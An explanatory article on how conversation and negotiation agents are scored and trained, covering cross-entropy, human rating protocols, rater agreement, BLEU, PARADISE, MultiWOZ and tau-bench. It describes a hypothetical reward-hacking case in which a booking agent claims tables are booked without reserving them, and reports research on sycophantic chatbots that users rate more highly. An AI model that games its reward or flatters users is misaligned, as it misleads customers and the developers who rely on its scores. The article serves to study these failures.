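# Measurable scores for conversation and negotiation, and how they are used to train dialogue agents

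## What a conversation score is and what training needs from it

A dialogue agent is a computer program that holds a conversation, usually in text, with a person or another program. Most now run on a large language model, a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Developers improve the model by training it, which means running an automatic procedure that adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to raise or lower some measured quantity. "A good conversation" is not a quantity, so developers choose a measure they can compute or collect and hope that it improves when the conversations do. The measure might be how well the model predicts the words people wrote, whether the agent booked a table, what price it obtained, or how many users pressed the thumbs-up button.

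A number like this is a proxy metric, a measurable score that stands in for a quality people care about but cannot measure directly. In their university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the term slightly more narrowly, for formulas that a computer can evaluate with little computation when a task has no single right answer. In their example, a program scores a machine translation by counting how many words it shares with a human's. An excellent translation might share none of those words, but researchers used the count anyway because it took little computation and they could run it as often as they liked. Human ratings are also proxies in the wider sense, because a four out of five is what one person entered in a form, and the conversation may have been better or worse than that.

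### What "good" means for three kinds of agent

Some agents exist to complete a task, such as booking a flight. In the older design that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the program has a form with blanks, called slots, for details such as the city, date and time, and it asks questions until it has filled them. The task success rate is the share of conversations in which the system completed the task correctly, for example by booking the right flight or putting the right event in the calendar. The slot error rate is a finer measure. It divides the number of wrong, missing or superfluous entries by the number of entries there should have been. If a user asks for an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in room Gates 104, and the system records the right person and room but puts the time as 11:30, one of the three slots is wrong. The slot error rate is then 1/3, while the task success rate counts the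 conversation as a failure. Developers may also count the turns or seconds a conversation took.

Newer task agents change records directly, and a program can inspect the records afterwards. In *τ-bench* (2024), a test for customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer from a written instruction that the agent cannot see. The agent talks to this customer and calls software tools that read or alter the company's database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. The retail tasks, of which *Counsel* (2026) uses 115, also require the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as the price to pay. The comparison is possible because the designers wrote each instruction so that only one outcome is correct. A curt agent that makes the right change scores as well as a pleasant one, because the comparison ignores manners.

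Agents that converse freely leave no database to inspect. Jurafsky and Martin point out that there is no "correct conversation", and that the best one can do is ask people what they think or, more cheaply, have a language model (a judge model) grade the conversation instead. What people want also depends on the occasion, since someone in distress wants something different from someone killing time on a train. One response is to split "good" into parts. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tests emotional support in conversations with simulated people seeking help. For role-played social scenes, it averages seven scores: reaching one's goal, being believable, the relationship, knowledge gained, keeping secrets, obeying social rules, and material benefit. Averaging gives keeping secrets the same weight as material benefit, a judgment about what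 matters in conversation that isn't obviously right.

A negotiating agent talks to a counterpart who wants something different and tries to reach a worthwhile agreement. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes win-lose bargaining, such as haggling over a used bicycle, from win-win negotiation, where both sides can gain, for instance because they value the items on the table differently. The outcome of haggling over a price can be scored with a formula. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each side has a reservation value, the worst price it will accept. At a price $p$, the buyer's utility is $r_{\text{buyer}} - p$ and the seller's is $p - r_{\text{seller}}$. Both get zero if there is no deal.

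Say the buyer will pay up to 100 and the seller will take no less than 70. Any price in between suits both. At a price of 80 the buyer gets 20 of the 30 available, or two thirds. If the seller instead needs at least 110, no price suits both, and the right result is to walk away. This is why the share of negotiations that end in a deal makes a poor score when it stands alone. Zhang and colleagues write the agent's expected utility as a product:

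$$\mathbb{E}[u] = P(\text{deal}) \times \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{deal}]$$

An agent that always reaches a deal has a perfect first factor, whatever price it pays. Negotiation has been called "semi-verifiable" because a program can check the terms of the deal but has no comparable way to check the reasoning and language that led to it.

### Token probabilities, loss and gradient

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four tokens. The model produces a raw score for each one: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by their total. For "all" this gives 3.32 / 7.49, or 0.44. The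 others come to 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

In a dialogue, the text so far includes the conversation up to that point. Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, give the probability of a whole text $x$ in a context $c$, here a reply and the conversation before it, as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in place:

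$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Likelihood training takes conversations that people really had and adjusts the model so that the human replies become more probable. The quantity that training changes the model to raise or lower is the objective, and an objective to be lowered is a loss. The loss in likelihood training is the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

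Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $w_t$ is the token the human wrote at position $t$, $w_{<t}$ is everything before it, $\theta$ is the set of model parameters, and the logarithm is natural. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and the loss grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. At every position the model gets the human's earlier tokens as input, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing.

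Take a restaurant's human reply of three tokens, "It is booked", and suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The probability of the whole reply is their product, 1/64. The three negative logarithms are 1.386, 0.693 and 2.079, and their average, the cross-entropy, is 1.386. Perplexity is the same information on a friendlier scale:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L} = p(w_{1:T})^{-1/T} = 64^{1/3} = 4$$

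On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and the minimum is 1. If training raises the probability of "booked" from 0.125 to 0.25, the reply's probability doubles to 1/32, the loss drops to 1.155 and the perplexity drops to about 3.17. Jurafsky and Martin note that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it is best to compare perplexities only between models that split it the same way. Whether lower perplexity goes with better conversation has to be tested empirically.

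To lower the loss, the training program has to work out which way to move each parameter, and there may be billions of them. It uses the gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly and the rest stayed the same. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the program repeats this on more text.

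All of this depends on the loss changing smoothly. In the "thanks for" example, if the human wrote "all", the loss at that position is 0.814. Raising the raw score of "all" by 0.05 lowers the loss to 0.786, and raising it by 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.759, so doubling the increase about doubles the improvement. An objective that changes this way is differentiable, which means it has a gradient that training can follow.

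### Why most scores of interest have no gradient

Now suppose the score is 1 if the agent books the right table and 0 otherwise. The customer asked for seven o'clock. When the agent fills in the reservation, the model assigns "seven" a probability of 0.48 and "eight" 0.52, and the program picks the more likely token. The agent books eight o'clock and scores 0. If a small change to a parameter raises the probability of "seven" to 0.481, the agent still books eight and still scores 0. The score jumps to 1 only when that probability passes 0.5. Its slope is therefore zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump, so gradient descent cannot use it to improve the parameters.

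Drawing the token at random instead leaves the same problem in each individual conversation. For any one draw, a tiny change in the probabilities either leaves the token as it was or swaps it for a different one, because there is no reply a hundredth of the way from "eight" to "seven".

*DTO* (Girard and Piccardi, 2026) distinguishes two obstacles to training a model on the gradient of a text-quality score. Traditional measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a machine's text shares with a human reference, and because a count changes in whole steps, these measures have no gradient. Other measures are themselves neural networks and are differentiable, but they take finished text as input, and the gradient cannot pass back through the step where the model's probabilities become a definite token. Conversation adds a third obstacle, because much of the scoring happens outside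 any network, where it cannot be differentiated. It may depend on a restaurant's database, the counterpart's decision to accept, or a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Likelihood training escapes these problems because the model writes nothing during it. The human's tokens stay fixed and only their probabilities move. The price is that the loss measures something other than what a user will meet. *EMO* (2023) puts the difference in two formulas. With $P$ for the distribution of human text, $Q_\theta$ for the model's, and $f$ for some measure of quality, likelihood training raises

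$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\log Q_\theta(x)]$$

while the evaluation afterwards looks at

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_\theta}[f(x)]$$

The first is an average over what people wrote, and the second is an average over what the model writes. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2021) describe one consequence of this difference in *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. A model trained only to continue human text must continue its own text when it is used, and small errors can accumulate as the text grows.

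Training and evaluation also differ in scale. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) points out that the training loss applies to single tokens, whereas nearly all evaluations judge the entire output. In the reply "It is not booked", the cross-entropy formula gives "not" the same weight as "is", even though leaving out "not" would tell the customer the opposite. For negotiators in particular, as Zhan and colleagues observe, learning from human examples aims only at average human behaviour, which is a modest target for an agent meant to bargain well.

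Choosing tokens at random gets around the flat steps. If "seven" has probability 0.48, the agent books the right time in 48% of conversations over many trials, and at 0.49 it does so in 49%. The average score therefore changes smoothly, even though individual scores do not. Policy-gradient methods estimate the slope of this average from sampled replies, and a reward model can supply the scores where people are too slow to give them.

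### Two demands, and what happens when a score becomes a target

A score used for training must therefore meet two separate requirements. Conversations with higher scores must actually be better, and training must be able to optimize the score, either through a gradient or through a method that needs only scores on samples. A score can easily meet one requirement and fail the other. Cross-entropy is easy to optimize, but how well it tracks quality is an open question for each use. A check of whether the right table was booked tracks a booking agent's quality closely, but it has no gradient, and after a twenty-turn conversation it gives a single yes or no without showing which turn went wrong. A panel of thoughtful human judges might track quality best, but no developer can consult one a million times in a training run.

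A score also needs to keep tracking quality as training changes the model. Jurafsky and Martin give Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This happens because developers choose a score that agrees with their own opinion of conversations they have looked at, and training then moves the model towards whatever scores highest. That can include conversations unlike any the developers looked at, where the score may not agree with their opinion.

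Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores on its own output, and the score that a reply or a conversation receives is called its reward. Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not improve, or even harms, the quality it is meant to measure. For example, a developer might notice that in a restaurant's old transcripts the sentence "Your table is booked" almost always followed a real booking, and write a program that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's last message contains that sentence. During training, the agent sometimes produces the sentence without having called the reservation tool. Those conversations receive the full reward, even when the restaurant is full, so training makes them more probable. Eventually the agent tells every customer that their table is booked without making any reservations, and still gets a near-perfect score.

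Training raised the probability of whatever the program rewarded, so this can happen without the model intending to deceive. Checking the reservation database instead of the wording, as *τ-bench* does, would prevent the model from earning reward this way. It would not catch an agent that talks a hesitant caller into an unwanted booking, because that booking looks like any other in the database.

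## Collecting human judgements to measure against

To check whether a score tracks the quality of open conversation, developers need to compare it with people's opinions. Raters can judge each reply or the whole conversation, and they can give a number or choose between two systems. They can answer one overall question or several narrow ones, and either talk to the system themselves or read a transcript of someone else's conversation with it. These choices affect the cost, the faults that raters notice, and sometimes which system is rated higher.

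### Replies or conversations, numbers or choices

Marking each reply shows where a conversation went wrong, and a short chat yields half a dozen judgements instead of one. But it can miss faults that span several replies, such as a bot asking about your pets in its second message and again in its fifth, because each question is acceptable on its own. Rating the whole conversation can catch these faults, but it relies on the rater's memory. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) mark every reply and then give a final rating. The final rating was more closely related to the marks for later replies than for earlier ones, possibly because the workers remembered the later replies better.

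A rating from one to five is quick to give, and a developer can collect it for a single system. However, people are less reliable at placing something on a scale than at telling which of two things is better, and one person may give a four where another gives a three. Smith and colleagues found that their ratings depended heavily on the day they collected them, so they had to test all their bots at the same time. Asking people to choose between two systems avoids the scale, but it doesn't show how good either system is. The number of pairs also grows quickly, with ten systems making 45 pairs.

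Having raters read conversations takes less work than having them chat, because researchers can reuse old transcripts or have a bot talk to itself to produce new ones. But a reader never has to work out how to answer a baffling reply. Expert raters tend to agree with each other more than crowdworkers do, which lets researchers detect smaller differences, but experts are harder to recruit. Neither group is necessarily the public that the system is for.

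Smith and colleagues measured how much all this matters. Their crowdworkers played a character described in two sentences, opened with "Hi!" and exchanged six messages each way with a bot. The bots are out of date, but the comparison is still useful because the differences between them were known. The main bot, BlenderBot3B, had 2.7 billion parameters and a rule that made its replies at least 20 tokens long. Its three opponents were the same model without that rule, a version with 90 million parameters, and a model the size of BlenderBot3B that had learned from Reddit but had no further training on dialogue. The table gives BlenderBot3B's win rate when workers were asked which bot they would prefer for a long conversation.

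| How workers judged | Against the version with no minimum length | Against the small version | Against the Reddit-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose between two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Read two human–bot conversations and chose | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Read two conversations of bots with themselves and chose | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Marked each reply of one bot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
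| Rated one bot at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Workers who saw both bots side by side strongly preferred the longer replies, while those who saw one bot at a time showed little preference, perhaps because length is easy to notice only in comparison. The Reddit-only model lost most heavily when workers chose between its replies and its rival's during a chat, where a nonsensical answer is hard to miss. The figure there is as high as 93% partly because the researchers left out the opening turn and credited each conversation to the bot that won more of its turns. Counting the turns individually gives 82%, still the largest figure in the column.

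BlenderBot3B came out ahead in almost every comparison, so the protocol mostly changed the margin, but it could also change which model ranked higher. When workers marked replies one at a time, they found 39% of the Reddit-only model's replies interesting, compared with 35% for the version with no minimum length. At the end of the same conversations, they rated the Reddit-only model lower for interestingness, at 3.30 out of 5 compared with 3.76.

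The methods also differ in cost. Choosing between replies took about 5.7 hours of paid work for each pair of models and each question, and choosing between conversations took about 6.0. Rating one bot took 4.4 hours and covered all three of the study's questions (preference, humanness and interestingness). Comparing two models on all three would therefore take about 9 hours of single-bot ratings or 17 to 18 hours of choices. The saving is worthwhile if the models differ in general quality, but not if they differ mainly in length.

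### Overall quality or separate attributes

A single overall question doesn't show a developer what to fix, so See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, asked about separate qualities. They built 28 versions of one chatbot, varying how often it repeated itself, how rare its words were, how closely it stuck to the partner's last message and how often it asked questions. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version and then answered eight questions, mostly on a scale of one to four, about enjoyment (the paper's "engagingness"), interest, listening, fluency, making sense, repetition, curiosity about the partner, and whether the chatbot seemed human. Because the researchers set the properties themselves, they could see how changing each one affected the ratings, which a correlation across existing chatbots would not have shown.

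Repetition mattered most. In the original bot, 47% of two-word sequences had already appeared in its earlier messages, compared with 5% in human conversation. Suppressing the repeats raised the bot's enjoyment score from 2.35 to 2.89, compared with 3.31 for human partners. Asking more questions also helped, up to a point. Enjoyment peaked at 3.07 in a version that asked a question in about 66% of its messages, whereas humans did so in 29%. A version that asked in 49% was among the best-rated listeners. More specific wording also raised enjoyment until the bot began to produce nonsense. None of these changes made the bot seem human. The version people enjoyed most scored 2.42 for seeming human, compared with 3.40 for real people. A developer who measured quality by how human the bot seemed would have missed most of the improvement.

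Before the main test, See and colleagues read 100 examples themselves and picked a setting that made the bot less likely to ignore its partner. The crowdworkers rated that version a slightly worse listener. The researchers suspect that the crowdworkers minded slightly odd replies more than the researchers did, and minded bland, unrelated replies less.

In the other result, the more specific bots barely improved their interestingness ratings on the four-point scale, and one scored 2.90, below the baseline's 2.96. Yet when new workers read pairs of transcripts and chose the more interesting speaker, they picked that bot 56% of the time and the most specific one tested 84% of the time. The second test changed three things at once. Workers chose instead of rating, read instead of chatting, and judged the speaker, whereas the first test had asked how interesting "this conversation" was. The paper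 suggests that people in the first test may have been rating the task of making small talk in character, which limits how interesting a conversation can be.

### How much raters agree, and why it matters

If two people rate the same replies and disagree, at least one of them is not measuring what the developer had in mind. Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which independent raters give the same answers. The plain percentage of matching answers is misleading, because raters who answered at random would match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

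$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose Ann and Ben each mark the same 100 replies as good or bad. They both call 50 good and both call 20 bad. Ann alone calls another 10 good, and Ben alone calls another 20 good. They agree on 70% of the replies, so $p_o = 0.70$. Ann calls 60% of the replies good and Ben 70%, so by chance they would both say "good" on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of replies and both say "bad" on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. Expected chance agreement is therefore $p_e = 0.54$, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

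If the same two raters judge 100 replies from a much better bot, each might like 95 and object to five that the other liked. They would agree on 90% of the replies, but chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa would be slightly below zero. When nearly all the replies are good, raters can agree on almost every one and still provide no usable information about which are worse.

Disagreement between human raters limits how accurate an automatic score can be shown to be. If every reply is either good or bad, and each rater judges correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, then two raters would agree on 68% of replies (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). A perfect automatic score would agree with either rater on only 80%, because each of the rater's mistakes would count against it, so a developer with only one rater's labels could not show that the score was more accurate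 than that. Using the majority verdict of three raters would raise the perfect score's agreement to 89.6%, because that is how often the majority would be right.

Developers often treat the rate at which humans agree with each other as a ceiling, and announce when an automatic judge has reached it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the same arithmetic, a judge model that is right only 75% of the time, and so less accurate than each of the humans, would agree with the majority of three humans on 69.8% of replies, compared with 68% agreement between two humans.

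*What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional-support replies, reports a kappa of only 0.40 between two experts rating how far a reply endorses the user. Two judge models, compared with the average of the experts' ratings, scored between 0.63 and 0.72 on this and two other attributes. According to the paper, these figures do not mean that the judges outperformed the experts, because averaging removes individual quirks.

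### Keeping the human standard up to date

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company collects human judgements at scale for Beam, a large language model whose parameters anyone can download. Annotators rate Beam's replies from one to five on nine attributes: safety, correctness, following explicit constraints, understanding what the user wants, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. They also choose between Beam's reply and an anchor, another model's reply to the same prompt. Five annotators judge each pair of replies.

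Reflection uses these labels to calibrate two automatic graders. The first is a judge model that compares whole systems. An automated search tries different wordings of the judge's instructions and keeps those that bring its verdicts closest to the human ones. The second is a reward model, which predicts how well people will receive a reply and supplies the reward during training.

Every two weeks, Reflection collects new human labels on replies from the latest version of Beam to 200–300 prompts, because what people care about shifts as the model changes. When Beam was weak, coverage influenced preferences most. As it improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more, presumably because replies that all answer the question differ mainly in how much padding they contain. A judge calibrated only on the early labels would have kept giving too much weight to coverage after people's preferences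 had shifted towards focus. Reflection calls human judgement its main defence against a model that learns to score well with its graders instead of writing replies people like.

The nine attributes on the form are less separate than they appear. Reflection found one underlying "quality" factor that correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. Good replies may be good in most respects, or annotators may form a general impression and let it influence all nine answers. The correlation fits both explanations. If the second is right, a developer would learn little more from nine ratings than from one.

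According to the report, the judge's nine-attribute rubric exceeds the ceiling of agreement between human raters. The human label is the average of the three annotators, out of five, who agree most closely. If the five ratings are 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, the label is 4.67, while the average of all five is 3.4. Dropping the two dissenters removes careless answers but also sincere minority views, which makes the label easier to match than a typical individual's ratings. Exceeding the ceiling on these labels is therefore good evidence that the judge has learned the majority's preferences. A more persuasive check is that the judge's comparisons implied Beam would beat the rival model GLM 5.2 in 56.5% of cases, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%. However, this check covers only one pair of models, and two graders can reach the same average while disagreeing about many individual replies.

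### When experts share a rubric and still disagree

Discarding dissenting judgements makes sense if they are noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the training method Dynalize, points to a case where they seem not to be. It cites *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies by four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used a rubric that described every point on eight five-point scales, and they practised together for 90 minutes beforehand.

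The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight scales. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. Values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. The values for individual scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the value for all scales pooled was 0.269. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on attention deficit disorder.

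The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly a reply conveys the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 96% of those that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews afterwards showed that the stricter rater wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if the reply was not presented as therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, a score that neither rater gave, and a model trained on such averages would learn a standard that no psychiatrist in the study applied.

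Three raters are too few to show how much psychiatrists disagree in general. The low correlations are also partly due to the effect in Ann and Ben's second example. The psychiatrists' ratings averaged between 3.6 and 4.2, and when most replies get similar marks, even modest disagreement outweighs the differences between them. The split over boundaries is harder to dismiss, because it was consistent and both sides could give their reasons. More raters would measure such a split more precisely, but someone at the company would still have to decide whether the model should give the reminder.

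Experts in this field can agree. The two experts in *What Users Cannot See* reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply soothes the user. They may have agreed more than the psychiatrists did because they were describing what a reply does rather than judging whether it was adequate.

### Approval is a proxy too

Raters can also agree with each other and approve of something that is bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this with sycophancy, which means telling users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, in each of which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each person read an AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the community. In another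 experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were more convinced that they had been right, by 62% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 participants and the same reduction in willingness to repair a conflict.

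The other chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to find fault, so some of the gap may come from that chatbot pushing people towards an apology, and the experiment cannot show how either chatbot compares with a neutral adviser. The outcomes were also only intentions that people stated straight after the chat, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. Even so, a developer who compared these two chatbots by asking users about quality would have picked the one that left users less willing to make up, and training on such ratings would push a model the same way.

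Asking people directly whether an AI is flattering them might not help much, since participants called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. An outside reader is better placed to notice flattery, as the Reddit community was when it judged the original disputes. Taking part in a conversation makes nonsense easier to spot but can make flattery harder to spot, so a developer who worries about both needs ratings from both participants and outside readers.

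Human preferences are still needed. Baldo and colleagues cite the psychiatrists' disagreement, yet they train a counselling model on preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. They argue that a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include, while a choice between two replies can reflect qualities that are hard to put into words. Their data give this some support. A reward model trained on the psychologists' preferences correctly predicted about 78% of the choices in a test set, compared with 50% for guessing, so the choices follow some pattern. Part of that pattern may be superficial, such as a preference for certain openings or longer replies. But a developer who discarded the choices for that reason would have only the written rubric, and the psychiatrists could not agree on how to apply theirs.

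## Choosing an automatic score

Between rounds of human judgement, developers rely on scores that a program computes. The oldest compare the agent's words with a human-written reply. Others check whether the agent completed its task, apply a neural network trained to recognise good replies, or have a language model grade the conversation against written criteria. Negotiation agents also have scores based on the terms of the deal. The choice depends largely on which qualities a developer can safely leave out of the score, since training does nothing to preserve them.

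### Overlap with a reference reply

BLEU came to dialogue from machine translation. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, describe it as n-gram precision with a penalty for short output, an n-gram being a run of $n$ words. In the usual version, $p_n$ is the share of the reply's $n$-word runs that also occur in the human reference, $c$ is the length of the reply and $r$ is the length of the reference:

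$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Suppose the user writes "Would you like to come to dinner on Saturday?" and the human reference reply is "Yes, I would love to come." An agent that replies "Sounds great, what time?" accepts just as warmly, but none of its four words occurs in the reference, so $p_1$ and BLEU are both 0. Another agent replies "Yes, I would love to paint." This matches five of six words, four of five pairs, three of four triples and two of three four-word sequences. The reply is as long as the reference, so there is no length penalty. The product of the four fractions is 1/3, and its fourth root is 0.76, or 76 on the scale of 0 to 100 that most papers use.

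Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, so one unlucky reply doesn't reduce the total to zero. Pooling doesn't help when sensible replies regularly differ from the reference, as they normally do in conversation. Collecting several references for each message helps a little, but no collection can cover everything a person might reasonably say. METEOR, a later measure, also accepts synonyms, and BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context. Both still compare the reply with a reference, so an agent that politely declines the dinner invitation would score poorly if the human who wrote the reference had accepted.

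Overlap scores are also easy to game. F-1, one such score, balances the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference against the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. Mehri and Eskenazi built a fixed reply from the ten most common tokens in a dataset, including the full stop, the comma, "the" and "of". It scored an F-1 of 25.6 when used to answer every message, 3.6 points above a model trained on the data.

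BLEU takes almost no compute to run, and it suits output that has almost only one correct wording, such as reading a booking reference and a time back to a customer. There is little reason to choose it for open conversation.

### Task success against the cost to the user

An agent can be right and still be a nuisance. Earlier researchers had compared two telephone agents that gave train times. One asked callers to confirm each detail explicitly. It succeeded more often than its rival, but its conversations were about twice as long, and nobody could say whether the extra success was worth the extra time. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed letting the users' own satisfaction settle the exchange rate:

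$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ measures task success. The evaluator lists the facts that the user and agent should exchange, such as the departure city and the train's time, and compares the values in the finished conversation with an answer key. The calculation has the same form as the kappa for two raters, with the key in place of one rater. Each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the total number of utterances or the number that repair misunderstandings. The function $\mathcal{N}$ converts every quantity into standard deviations from its average, which puts seconds, utterances and kappas on one scale. Users fill in a satisfaction survey, and linear regression finds the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ that best predict their answers.

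Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 users. The regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, which is subtracted. It dropped the number of utterances, partly because the long conversations were mostly those with many repairs. A conversation one standard deviation above average in both success and repairs would therefore score 0.40 − 0.78 = −0.38, below the average of 0. The agent that confirmed everything had higher success (a mean kappa of 0.83 against 0.66) but needed 27 repair utterances per conversation against about 10, so its overall score was lower (−0.44 against 0.44). With so few users, even that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

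Once a developer has the weights, the surveys can stop, but the weights may apply only to those users and that task. Walker and colleagues warned against using them for other agents without testing. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), researchers later tried the method on three working systems, for email, voice dialling and train schedules, and its predictions were much better for the train system than for the dialling one. The success measure also gives an agent the same credit for finding a slow local train as for finding an express. Because the weights are based on user satisfaction, faults that users don't notice have no effect on the weights. The method makes most sense where speed and accuracy conflict and there are enough survey answers to fit the weights properly.

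### The MultiWOZ combined score

Much of the research on task-oriented agents after 2018 used MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations in which one person looked for restaurants, hotels, trains and the like and another played the information service. The agent being tested writes the next reply at each point in a recorded conversation, so the user's later messages never respond to the agent's replies.

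Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, explain the three standard scores. The inform rate is the share of conversations in which the last venue or train that the agent offered meets the user's constraints, for every kind of service the user wanted. The success rate is the share in which the agent also mentioned every detail the user asked for, such as a phone number or postcode. BLEU stands in for fluency. Many papers add them up with a formula that *Simulated Chats for Building Dialog Systems* (2020) credits to work by Mehri and colleagues from 2019, and that *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025) still reports:

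$$\text{Combined} = \frac{\text{Inform} + \text{Success}}{2} + \text{BLEU}$$

A system with an inform rate of 90, a success rate of 80 and a BLEU score of 18 gets a combined score of 85 + 18 = 103. This number is not a percentage, and one point of BLEU counts as much as two points of success. If the success rate fell to 72 and BLEU rose to 22, the combined score would still be 103, although the system would have failed to give the user something they needed in 80 more of the 1,000 test conversations.

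This happens with real systems too. Nekvinda and Dušek rescored 13 of them with a single program. LAVA, a system trained by reinforcement learning, had an inform rate of 95.9, a success rate of 93.5 and a BLEU score of 10.8. HDSA had 87.9, 79.4 and 20.7. Their combined scores work out at 105.5 and 104.4, which are almost equal, but HDSA failed about three times as many conversations. LAVA's inform and success rates were higher than those of the human replies in the dataset (93.7 and 90.9), but its replies contained only 708 different three-word sequences, compared with 25,212 in the human ones. The formula doesn't directly measure variety, and the three systems trained by reinforcement learning had the least varied replies.

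The inform and success rates also leave out errors that would matter to a customer. The agents write placeholders such as "[phone]" where the real value belongs, so the rates don't penalize a wrong number. The database has no record of which bookings are possible, so nobody can check whether a booking would have gone through.

Published figures are also hard to compare. *Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) ran the same human replies through two published scoring programs and got inform rates of 75.7% and 90.0%, because the programs treated train conversations differently. Nekvinda and Dušek found that UBAR scored higher than AuGPT on BLEU with one style of placeholder (17.6 to 16.8) but lower with another (16.7 to 17.0). The combined score is now useful mainly for comparison with older systems, and only if the same program scores them all.

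### Checking the final database

In *τ-bench*, a program compares the final database with the expected one, so the agent has to cancel the right flight instead of writing a placeholder. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the program also checks the agent's messages for any required facts by simple text matching. The expected database can come from replaying the correct actions, as the UK Government BEIS evaluation code does for most of the newer banking tasks. The benchmark also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, succeeds four times in a row only 41% of the time.

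The method has spread widely. In *$\tau^2$-Bench* (June 2025), both the agent and the customer can act on the system. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, added voice calls and a bank with 698 internal documents. The agents in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) build an on-screen form for the customer to fill in, and are still scored on whether the final database matches exactly. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) have a model build the customer-service agent, then score that agent by running it with simulated customers.

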